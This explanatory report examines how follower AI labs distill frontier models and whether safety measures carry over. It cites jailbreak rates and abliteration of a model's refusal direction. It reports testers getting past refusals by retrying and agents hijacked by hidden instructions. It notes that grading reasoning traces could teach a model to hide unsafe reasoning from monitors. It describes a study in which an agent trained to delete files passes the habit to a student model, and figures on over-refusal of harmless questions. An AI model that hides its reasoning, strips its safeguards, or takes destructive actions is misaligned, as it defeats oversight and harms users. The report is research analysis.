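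DeepSeek also published changes to model design. Epoch AI credits three techniques with helping DeepSeek build the best open pretrained model of its time with a tenth of the computation Meta used for Llama 3. A developer with more chips can apply such techniques to a larger model. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said DeepSeek had come up with new ideas and "built them on top of other people's work", according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*.

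OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about how they train their models, which makes it harder to show that any of them uses a particular follower's method. The use of followers' models is easier to see. In July 2026, Hsiao reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models.

### Whether labs are publishing less

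OpenAI has become more secretive about at least some of its main advances. It published GPT-3's size in 2020, but in 2024 it published neither o1's size nor its training recipe. Companies trying to catch up had a reason to be more open. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, wanted to prove to other Chinese engineers that domestic teams could deliver "hardcore innovation", according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. That would be hard to prove if DeepSeek hid its methods.

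In 2025 DeepSeek went further and let outside scientists examine its models for a paper in *Nature*. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* calls this rare for an AI company. However, the code DeepSeek lists alongside R1's weights is only for running the model, not for training it.

Companies' decisions about releasing weights are easier to track, and they have moved both toward and away from openness. Baidu had been committed to closed models but released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 after R1's success. By April 2026, Epoch saw signs that Alibaba was moving toward closed releases, and Meta reportedly planned to keep its next model closed at first and eventually offer open versions.

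These cases don't establish a general decline in publishing. They also concern weights more than methods, and a company can withhold its weights while still publishing papers. But when a follower stops publishing, its methods spread more slowly to everyone else, including the frontier labs.

### Whether safety methods spread as fast

In its announcement of o1, OpenAI also described teaching the model the company's safety rules and how to reason about them before answering. On difficult prompts, including jailbreaks (requests designed to get around a model's refusals), o1-preview, an early version of o1, gave safe responses 93.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o.

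Four months later, DeepSeek had matched o1's mathematics but not its resistance to misuse. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of risky questions, compared with 9.0% for o1. When DeepSeek added jailbreak instructions, R1's rate rose to 85.9% and o1's to 12.1%. Part of the difference may come from filters around o1, which refused 79.8% of the jailbreak questions. But R1 also did worse than DeepSeek's own V3, a weaker reasoner that gave unsafe answers to 36.4% of the jailbreak questions when tested without a filter.

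To train R1 for safety, DeepSeek built a grader from 106,000 responses labeled safe or unsafe. It used rewards from graders of this kind only in the last 400 steps of reinforcement learning, because a model may learn to exploit a trained grader during longer training. Safety methods may therefore be harder to replicate than methods for mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

DeepSeek could more easily have copied another of OpenAI's safety practices. OpenAI decided not to train o1's reasoning traces to comply with its policies, so that it could monitor them for signs such as an intention to manipulate the user. DeepSeek's safety grader scored the traces as well as the answers, which could teach a model to hide unsafe reasoning. DeepSeek wanted its traces to be pleasant to read, so following OpenAI's practice would have conflicted with its product plans.

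That conflict illustrates a more general difference in incentives. A better training method gives a developer a more useful model to sell or show off, while a safeguard mostly protects other people and makes the model refuse some users' requests. DeepSeek accepted slightly worse performance to stop R1 from mixing languages, because users preferred the result. Its filter against harmful use raised refusals on the ordinary safety test from 5.6% to 27.3%, a change customers are less likely to welcome.

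A follower may still adopt safeguards if the law requires them, business customers ask for them, or it fears a scandal. These pressures are strongest on a service that the company runs under its own name. With DeepSeek's filter, the share of jailbreaks that drew an unsafe answer from R1 fell to 4.3%, but the filter does not come with the downloaded model. Developers who run the model themselves decide whether to add comparable controls, as DeepSeek advised.

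## How much copying contributes to catching up

Training on a frontier lab's outputs probably helps a follower reach some capabilities sooner. American officials, the labs and independent researchers disagree about how much sooner.

Suppose a frontier lab reaches a certain level in January and a follower reaches it in June, five months later. If the follower would have needed until August without the lab's outputs, copying saved it two months. More generally, let L be the actual delay and L₀ the delay there would have been without frontier outputs. The contribution of copying is

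D = L₀ − L

Researchers can measure L, but they can only estimate L₀, because it describes something that didn't happen.

L₀ depends on what the follower is assumed to lose. If a lab closes the follower's accounts, the follower can still use public datasets and open-weight models that other developers trained on the same lab's text. Losing those too would delay it further. The follower would also adapt, for example by paying experts to write solutions, so D is smaller than the setback from deleting the copied data and changing nothing else. Part of the effect may also be extra spending rather than delay.

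In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones and ones derived from the United States. They list five American contributions: distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and returning researchers, and help from American models. They single out distillation because its influence is plausibly large and it may be easier to stop. But Chinese developers could depend heavily on American technology even if distillation saved them little time.

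### Why a narrowing gap does not settle the question

An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the gap between the top American and Chinese models on the Arena leaderboard fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. The article calls distillation a "major driver" of the change, but the leaderboard figures would look the same if better engineering had narrowed the gap.

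The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank, tracked the American lead over China on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI produces by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. According to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), the lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. SCSP, which supports action against unauthorized distillation, cautions that "convergence does not establish causation".

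These dates fit poorly with the idea that large collection campaigns closed the gap. US agencies date the campaigns from at least late 2024. Most of the narrowing had already happened by then, and the gap widened during 2025 while the alleged collection continued. Copying could still have had a large effect, because developers were already training on ChatGPT's answers in 2023, and the gap might have widened much more in 2025 without copying.

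Several other things changed at the same time. In the July 2026 podcast *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand suggested that Chinese developers had gained a lot of computing power through smuggled chips and data centers abroad. They also pointed to Chinese-made chips, purchased training data, and the small number of customers these companies have to serve. Chinese developers also learn from each other. People quoted in aiproem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* said DeepSeek supplies a strong open base model and the others close the remaining gap through post-training.

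A constant gap is no easier to interpret. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power might be expected to fall further behind each year, so copying could be what keeps the gap from growing.

### The case for a large share

The strongest claims come from the US government. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, and a US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap narrowed. CyberScoop reports that the agencies based their claim on the scale of the distillation campaigns since 2024. The agencies alleged that Moonshot alone had distilled 18 American models.

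Anthropic argues that Chinese labs stayed close by exploiting loopholes in export controls and carrying out large-scale distillation attacks. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, made a weaker claim in a statement quoted by Just Security, calling distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress.

The number of models and requests shows how much effort a company put into collecting outputs, but not how many months it saved. Distillation is cheap, so a company might do a lot of it for a modest advantage.

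A better reason to expect a large effect is that a frontier model's answers contain the results of computing that the follower did not have to pay for. Interconnects calls distillation a shortcut to more computing power, and notes that a Chinese company can access a banned model far more easily than it can smuggle and install tens of thousands of chips. Lambert also thinks Moonshot and MiniMax obtained enough text to improve a model's post-training meaningfully.

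The gains may also accumulate. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, Wildeford argues that distillation can give a developer a better starting point for its next models, especially as AI does more of the research. If so, a developer that saved two months on one model might save more on the next one.

An April White House memo, quoted in Lebovic (2026), *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, conceded that models built through unauthorized distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". It added that these models appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. If that is right, distillation may have narrowed the gap in benchmark scores more than the gap in useful ability. Lebovic thinks the concession was accurate until early 2026 but no longer always holds, and gives the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's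 GLM-5.1 as a counterexample.

### The case for a modest share

In February 2026 Lambert wrote that distillation was not crucial to the Chinese labs' post-training and that its effect would be hard to express as a time gap. Lambert returned to the subject after Thompson's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (2026) discussed competition from Chinese developers. According to Lambert, Thompson argued that distillation was becoming more important because Chinese labs were using the strongest American models to grade their own models' attempts during reinforcement learning.

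In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues the reverse. Mid-training and supervised fine-tuning, the stages where frontier outputs help most, account for much less of a model's improvement over its base model than they did before developers scaled up reinforcement learning. A developer could once have come close to the frontier by fine-tuning on about a million worked examples of agent tasks, but it now has much more to do afterward. For example, Lambert lists three rounds of reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning in Z.ai's recipe for GLM-5.

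Lambert objects to the cost of using frontier models as graders. At an assumed price of $10 to $50 per million tokens, grading 30 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each would cost roughly $3 million to $15 million. A large company could afford that, but attempts at long agent tasks can be many times longer, which would raise the cost, and waiting for a slow outside model would delay training. DeepSeek allegedly used Claude as a grader, but even if all 150,000 of its exchanges had been for grading, they would have covered only 0.5% of those 30 million attempts.

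In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Zyphra researcher Beren Millidge argues that labs behind the frontier could replace the outputs they copy from frontier models if they had to. American labs pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor for experts' written solutions, and China has plenty of experts who could do the same work. Millidge suspects that Chinese labs prefer to copy models because it is much cheaper and less trouble.

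A developer can also start without a teacher model by having its own model answer each problem many times, fine-tuning it on the best answers, and repeating the process. This takes more computing power, but Millidge says that getting a model to succeed occasionally is rarely the main obstacle in reinforcement learning. Developers have more trouble creating varied practice tasks and graders that a model can't exploit, and they have to do that work themselves.

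The newsletter Interconnected, which is separate from Lambert's Interconnects, reaches a similar conclusion from visits to Chinese labs. It describes distillation as a quick fix for a shortage of good data and predicts that losing it would be a "temporary setback". Independent developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax would suffer most, because labs inside large companies can use data from those companies' other businesses.

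Later events support part of this argument. When Lambert and Brand visited Chinese labs in April 2026, the labs seemed to use surprisingly little purchased data, but Brand warned that the labs may not have told them everything. By July, the two were hearing of new Chinese data companies and of labs that wanted to buy data. The division between independent developers and large companies looks less clear since Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest collection, though a company can copy a lot without depending on copying.

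A weakness in both arguments is that a follower may need to find a substitute for frontier outputs more than once. If American labs keep entering new fields first, a follower without access to their outputs has to build its own data for each field. It might eventually catch up in every field but still be late to each new one.

### Fable 5 and Kimi K3

Release dates provide a partial test of how much copying contributes. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 37 days later, on July 16. Z.ai had already released GLM-5.2 by then. Lambert concludes that Fable 5 probably contributed nothing to either model's training, but the US agencies alleged that Moonshot used it to train K3.

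Both could be nearly right. MiniMax allegedly switched to a new Claude model within a day of its release, and R1's main post-training runs took less than 12 days, so Moonshot had time to add some of Fable 5's outputs late in K3's training. But it did not have time to build K3 around them, because K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1, and its pretraining must have been finished or well advanced by June.

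K3's scores also suggest that Moonshot contributed a lot itself. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. If Opus 4.8 was one of K3's main teacher models, K3 surpassed it on most of these tests. However, Moonshot chose the benchmarks and may have combined the strengths of several teacher models.

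The dates rule out Fable 5 as the main source of K3's abilities, but they don't rule out earlier Claude models. Text from those models could also explain why K3's writing style resembles Claude's.

### Volume, choice of teacher and new skills

The companies alleged to have copied most don't tend to have the best models. Anthropic attributed almost four times as many exchanges to MiniMax as to Moonshot, and more than eight times as many to Alibaba. Yet Lambert and Brand put Moonshot and Z.ai at the top of the open-weight developers in July, ahead of Alibaba and MiniMax. They ranked DeepSeek, which had by far the fewest exchanges, level with Alibaba. This is weak evidence that copying isn't the main reason for the followers' success, because it covers only a few companies and Anthropic's figures leave out copying from other labs.

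Work on open training recipes suggests that a stronger model is not always a better teacher. The OpenThoughts team found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though R1 scored higher on some of the relevant benchmarks. Lambert reports that many researchers have since tried and failed to improve on such datasets with stronger teachers, and he is not sure that fine-tuning an Olmo model on Claude's full reasoning traces would make it smarter. If an old open-weight model is as good a teacher as the latest Claude, losing access to Claude would not slow a follower much.

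Lambert suspects that Chinese labs have solved this problem. Brand doesn't expect any lab to publish a comparison of a closed frontier model and an older open model as teachers, because the lab would have to reveal how it extracted the closed model's reasoning.

Copying probably helps most with skills that are new to a follower, where Lambert thinks a lab can "gain a few months on a specific domain". In mathematics and programming, where followers are already strong, their main task is to create problems that are hard for their own models, as frontier labs also do.

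GLM-5.3 shows that a follower can make rapid progress even when the leading model is hard to copy. Z.ai announced it four months after Claude Mythos Preview, which only trusted defenders could use. Z.ai may have learned related skills from weaker, publicly available Claude and GPT models, but it still had to develop much of the ability itself, unless it had unreported access to Mythos.

### From computing power to months

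In April 2026 Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation could let a follower match a broad range of frontier capabilities with several times less computing power. That would make up for much of a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, but not all of it. The saving could be far larger for a narrow set of skills.

Epoch based this on a few imperfect comparisons. Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 matched the science scores of models with several times as much pretraining, and the MATH scores of models with more than a hundred times as much. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

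A rough calculation converts such savings into time. If copying cuts the computing a follower needs by a factor *k*, and the follower's effective computing power grows by a factor *r* each year, then the time saved in months is

D = 12 · ln(k) / ln(r)

Better algorithms alone make *r* about 3. The last column of the table is for a follower that also triples its computing power every year, which makes *r* equal to 9.

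| Reduction in computing needed | Months saved with better algorithms alone | Months saved if computing power also triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 | 4 |
| 3-fold | 12 | 6 |
| 5-fold | 18 | 9 |

These figures probably overstate the effect of copying closed models. They are based on the assumptions that computing power is the follower's only obstacle and that the saving applies to every skill. Epoch's examples also measure the benefit of having any strong teacher, and a follower that lost access to Claude could still learn from R1 or another open-weight model. On MATH, most of the benefit may not require a teacher, since the Qwen model that DeepSeek trained only by reinforcement learning scored within 3 points of the distilled one.

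Recent estimates put followers only about four to seven months behind, so copying would matter even if it saved them little time. If it saves them three months, they would be seven to ten months behind without it. Lambert could therefore be right that most of a follower's ability comes from its own work, while copying still removes about a third of the delay.

### Experiments that could isolate the effect

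The most direct experiment would remove teacher data from an open recipe. Researchers could train one version of a model like Olmo 3 on text from closed frontier models, a second on text from older open-weight models, and a third on human solutions and the model's own best attempts. They would then give all three the same reinforcement learning and measure how much compute each needed to reach the same score. The comparison between the first two is the most relevant to closing accounts, because a follower that lost access to closed models could still use open-weight teachers.

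Developers have already run parts of this experiment. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without any worked solutions, came close to R1's score on AIME. This supports Millidge's claim that a developer can do without such examples. But R1-Zero's base model had been trained on web pages that contained OpenAI's outputs, and R1 differed from R1-Zero in other ways too. Millidge says Microsoft also deliberately developed a recent model's reasoning from scratch, but doubts that the company removed every reasoning trace from its training data, because so many are now online.

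The other approach is to compare followers before and after labs cut off their access. By late 2026 the gap seemed to be widening. 祁 (2026) notes in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") that no Chinese model was in the top ten of the latest Artificial Analysis index, a ranking that combines many tests. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth with 47.

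But Artificial Analysis had revised the index in late October to include harder reasoning, more realistic software and research tasks, and more private tests. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth under the previous version, so its fall can't be due to lost access. 祁 thinks the new tests may have exposed weaknesses the old ones missed, which would fit the White House's view that copies do best on selected benchmarks.

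The labs' measures against distillation also coincided with tighter limits on chips. AsiaOne reported on November 17 that Washington would further restrict China's access to chips. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists both export controls and the distillation crackdown among the pressures on Chinese labs, which may end up as much as nine months behind. A researcher who simply compared dates would attribute the effect of both policies to whichever one they were studying.

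A better comparison would score old and new models on the same tests and look for differences between developers. If Interconnected is right, independent labs should lose more ground than labs inside large companies, provided the chip limits affect both groups equally. Followers would keep the answers they had already collected, so they should lose ground first in skills that frontier models acquired after the cut-off.

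## Whether safeguards are copied along with capabilities

A model trained on a frontier model's outputs can copy only the safeguards that appear in those outputs, usually as refusals. Many of the frontier lab's safeguards operate outside the model, so they do not appear in its outputs. A developer that wants working solutions also has little reason to include refusals in the training data.

### Safeguards outside the model

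Classifiers, monitoring and account bans are part of the service a lab runs, so a student model doesn't inherit them. A developer that collects Claude's answers has to build its own versions, as DeepSeek did with the filter around R1. AISI notes that a company that controls access can also improve its safeguards when people find ways around them.

A lab's safeguards don't reliably stop dangerous skills from spreading through its model's answers. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning an open model on harmless-looking answers from a safeguarded model could close about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry capability between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model.

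### Refusals in the training data

Developers can copy refusals on purpose. The Olmo 3 team, for example, used DeepSeek-R1 to write some of its safety examples. DeepSeek allegedly collected Claude's replies to politically sensitive questions. Those replies would also teach a model restraint, but not the kind that protects people from cyberattacks or biological weapons. According to Graham Webster of Stanford, cited in The Next Web, Chinese AI rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. Chinese developers therefore have a stronger legal reason to copy restraint about politics than about hacking.

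A follower that collects solutions to programming problems gets few refusals, and it will probably discard those because they don't solve the problem. Its model then depends on refusals learned elsewhere, which the new training can weaken. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports this weakening in several model families. The researchers took student models that already refused harmful requests and trained them on a teacher's answers to harmless tasks. The students got better at the tasks but became more likely to comply with harmful requests. The template that formatted the training prompts made the damage worse. The researchers used LoRA, but they expect training all the parameters to cause damage too, though the amount may differ.

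Huang and colleagues' experiment with o1 fits this pattern, because their Qwen model did worse on one of three safety tests after training only on mathematics solutions.

Distillation can also make a model more cautious, though not always in useful ways. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares ordinary instruction-tuned models with models distilled from a reasoning teacher. In one type of attack, the distilled models leaked private information 49.7% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the ordinary models. But they also refused 32% of harmless questions about morality, compared with 0.5% for the ordinary models. The distilled models declined only about 8% of questions about events after their training data ended, even though they could not know the answers.

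### Passing on safety learned in pretraining

Developers usually teach a model to refuse in post-training, which changes a nearly finished model only slightly. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an alternative called safety pretraining. An earlier group had rewritten risky web pages before training a 1.7-billion-parameter model, SafeLM, on them. The group gave moderately unsafe pages safer wording and more context, and turned the most dangerous ones into educational articles and conversations in which an assistant refuses. SafeLM's refusals survive later fine-tuning much better than those of SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size.

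Pretraining is expensive, so Shang and colleagues tested whether SmolLM2 could learn this robustness from SafeLM through on-policy distillation. SmolLM2 responded to prompts from SafeLM's safety data, and SafeLM scored the responses. They also mixed in ordinary instruction-following examples to keep SmolLM2 useful.

They then fine-tuned every model once on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems unrelated to safety. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests before and after this training, averaged over four benchmarks. The last column shows each model's average score on four tests of general ability before the training.

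| Model | Complied before (%) | Complied after (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.2 | 0.8 | 27.4 |
| SmolLM2 with ordinary safety training | 2.6 | 14.2 | 48.0 |
| SmolLM2 distilled on SafeLM's own text | 0.3 | 15.5 | 46.5 |
| SmolLM2 distilled on-policy from an ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.8 | 15.8 | 48.1 |
| SmolLM2 distilled on-policy from SafeLM | 0.2 | 5.2 | 48.2 |

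Training the ordinary model for one pass over school mathematics made it more than five times as likely to comply with harmful requests. On-policy distillation from SafeLM prevented most of that increase. The student model also kept its general ability, which SafeLM largely lacks.

The student trained on SafeLM's own text is the closest match to a follower that collects a closed model's answers. It refused almost every harmful request at first, but after the mathematics training it complied more often than the model with ordinary safety training. This happened even though the student learned from SafeLM's full probabilities, which customers of a closed model usually don't get. A follower's model could therefore learn refusals from a frontier model, pass a safety test, and lose much of the protection in its next round of training.

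SafeLM also made larger models from another family more robust. After the mathematics training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned from SafeLM complied with 11.9% of harmful requests, compared with 16.7% for one that had received only ordinary safety training. The figures for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model were 11.6% and 18.7%.

The protection failed when someone deliberately trained against it. Shang and colleagues replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful examples and tested the SmolLM2 models on a different set of harmful questions. With 10% harmful data, the model distilled from SafeLM complied 51.0% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the ordinary one. With 20% or more, it had no advantage. SafeLM complied 23.2% of the time at that level, so the distilled models had inherited only part of its robustness.

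Shang and colleagues also tested whether distillation can transfer a gap in knowledge. Their teacher, Deep Ignorance, lacked certain hazardous biology knowledge because its developers had removed the material from its pretraining data. They distilled it into a more knowledgeable model to make that model forget the same material. After mathematics training, the student's score on a test of the material rose only from 31.3% to 32.0%. A model that had forgotten the material through a standard unlearning method started lower, at 28.1%, but recovered to 36.3%. However, the distilled student lost more general ability, averaging 51.4% against the other model's 56.9%.

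These experiments are good evidence that a developer can pass on robust safety if it tries to. But Shang and colleagues had only one safety-pretrained model to use as a teacher for refusals. Their method also requires the teacher's probabilities and prompts from its safety data. A follower that buys answers from a closed model usually has neither, so it is unlikely to acquire this robustness just by copying programming skills.

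### Unsafe habits in filtered data

Student models may also pick up traits that aren't visible in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student on only those numbers, and it too tended to name the cat as its favorite animal. The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student shared a base model.

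In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether agents can inherit a more dangerous habit this way. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to solve problems by deleting files and accounts. This teacher then wrote 400 plans for tasks that never called for deletion, such as reading files and writing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove" or "wipe", and trained a student from the same base model on the rest.

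They then gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which it could either delete something or choose a reversible action. In a second test, the student could investigate before acting, and the environment ran its commands. The table compares this student with the original model and with students of two harmless teachers.

| Model | Chose a destructive action first, single-step test (%) | Destroyed something, multi-step test (%) |
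|---|---|---|
| Original model, no extra training | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| Student of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks | 16.4 | 5.4 |
| Student of a teacher trained to choose reversible actions | 6.9 | 11.2 |
| Student of the teacher trained to delete | 35.5 | 33.9 |

Some of the increase in the single-step test came from the teachers' style of writing very short plans, rather than from the deleting teacher's habit. Students that copied this style committed to an action immediately. When the students could investigate first, those of the harmless teachers behaved much more like the original model, while the student of the deleting teacher still destroyed something in about a third of its attempts.

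The size of the effect is very uncertain. In three training runs with different random seeds, the student's first action was destructive 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of the time. These effects were also smaller than in the researchers' first evaluation, which used only 20 tasks. The student mostly obeyed explicit orders not to destroy anything. When the teacher had a more complicated habit of being destructive only after a trigger phrase, the student did not inherit it, but that teacher had also learned its habit less strongly.

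Dang and colleagues could not determine how the students picked up the habit from filtered plans. A second model that checked these plans removed only one of 1,200, and the students remained destructive. The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans, so the choice of which prompts survived may have revealed the habit even though each remaining plan looked harmless. But larger models inherited the habit even when the filter kept most of the data.

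König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, tested weakened refusals directly. They altered the internal activations of two 7-billion-parameter teachers to make them refuse less, had them answer harmless prompts, and trained students from the same base models on the answers. They measured how much of the weakness the student inherited as

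τ = (student's compliance − control student's compliance) / (altered teacher's compliance − original teacher's compliance)

where compliance is the percentage of 100 harmful requests that a model fulfilled, and the control student learned from the unaltered teacher. The most strongly altered Qwen teacher complied with 92% of the requests and its student with 60%. The original teacher complied with 4% and the control student with 6%, so τ = (60 − 6)/(92 − 4) ≈ 0.61. The corresponding figure for Llama was 0.32. A Llama teacher that complied with 45% of requests had almost no effect, and its student complied with only 5%.

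Both groups trained their students with LoRA, which may explain some of their results. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) repeated Cloud and colleagues' animal experiments and found that the effect disappeared when training updated all of a model's parameters. The effect also depended on the wording around the question. One Qwen student's chance of naming the wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) was the same as in training, but only to 12.9% without it.

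This explanation has gaps. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4.1 models they trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that training works. Nief and colleagues found no transfer of animal preferences in Llama 3.1, the model in which Dang and colleagues found their largest effect. A different mechanism may therefore be responsible for the destructive habit.

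Hidden traits are probably a small concern for a follower that copies Claude, because its base model differs from Claude's and Claude is a relatively well-behaved teacher. When Dang and colleagues trained a Qwen student with a Llama teacher, the destructive rate rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, but one of the three runs ended below the starting rate. The risk is greater for a developer that generates training data with an altered copy of its own base model, such as a copy modified never to refuse.

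### Removing refusals from open weights

Abliteration is one method of removing refusals from open-weight models. It relies on earlier research, cited by König and colleagues, which found that refusal depends mainly on a single direction in a model's internal activations. Suppressing that direction stops most refusals without retraining the model. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the company said it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, Axios reports.

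OpenAI took this into account when it assessed gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful tasks. This improved its performance, especially in biology, but on average it still performed worse than o3, OpenAI's closed model. The researchers concluded that the release might add some biological risk but would not significantly advance what the best models could do. They also warned that even small open models might eventually reach the level OpenAI classifies as high risk, and that safe releases would then need new methods.

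A test like this doesn't count refusals, which makes sense when the concern is a determined attacker. Refusals still matter when people use the model without modifying it, either through a company's service or as a download. The official tests of follower models measure the protection refusals provide in these cases.

### Official tests of follower models

The most detailed results are in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without adding filters, but tested the American models with the safeguards the public encounters, including classifiers. The comparison therefore shows what users of each model would face, but not whether Z.ai trained its model to refuse less than the American companies did.

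Whether GLM-5.2 refused hacking requests depended on how CAISI presented them. The model refused most of the 30 requests that CAISI wrote with an openly malicious or unauthorized purpose, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI gave it 10 tasks that required building an exploit step by step and had no openly malicious purpose.

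On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct.

GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a calendar entry. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system that kept developing new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

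Unlike most refusals, resistance to hijacking mainly protects the customer, which gives Z.ai a commercial reason to work on it.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and dual-use biology (research that can serve both useful and harmful ends). According to The Next Web, the model refused none of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. SaferAI's result for GLM-5.2 does not necessarily contradict CAISI's, because the model also refused none of CAISI's exploit tasks. It refused CAISI's requests when CAISI stated a malicious purpose.

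*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from trying to build exploits or attack simulated networks. The agencies switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure those models' full ability, so the results don't compare K3's safeguards with those around Claude or GPT in public use. Moonshot has since released K3's weights, according to TechInformed, so users can now remove any refusals it has.

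AISI found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but the testers got past these refusals by trying again a few times. Such refusals may discourage a casual user but won't stop a persistent one.

GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro all did offensive hacking work with little or no resistance, and their developers, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, are among the most important followers. Just Security argues that Chinese safeguards are consistently weak, citing an earlier CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. That claim is too broad, because GLM-5.2 refuses most openly malicious requests.

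### Published safety frameworks

Tests show how a model behaves, but not what its developer would do after discovering a new danger. Many large developers describe this in a safety framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities they test for and the precautions they will take at each level of capability.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, rates nine companies on their frameworks and five other areas. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies on evidence collected up to June 3. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, but DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and the French company Mistral had not. The Next Web reports that Z.ai also published none for GLM-5.2.

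Anthropic received a B− for its framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D− despite having no framework, because they had signed voluntary commitments and had dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers also found serious weaknesses in the published frameworks. Few gave measurable thresholds, OpenAI's framework let its leaders overrule the company's safety advisers, and xAI's named nobody with authority to enforce it.

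Z.ai and Alibaba ranked fifth and sixth overall, behind Meta but ahead of xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which all received failing ratings. Those three companies are American, Chinese and French, so a developer's nationality is a poor predictor of its rating.

The index measures disclosure better than it measures practice. The institute relies mainly on public information and cannot verify what companies report, so a company that takes precautions without disclosing them looks the same as one that takes none. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, neither of which shows how well a model resists misuse. The index also leaves out Moonshot and MiniMax.

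Even so, when a company publishes weights without a framework, outsiders have no stated threshold against which to judge the release, and the company can't reverse it later. Z.ai's two-week delay before releasing GLM-5.3 was a real precaution, but no published framework committed the company to do the same for its next model.

### Where followers are stricter

The same index includes benchmarks on which some followers do better than frontier labs. HELM Safety combines five tests, including resistance to jailbreaks and social bias. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that violate laws or company policies. The virology test uses hazardous questions that a model should refuse, and the agent test measures how often attacks and malicious requests succeed against AI agents.

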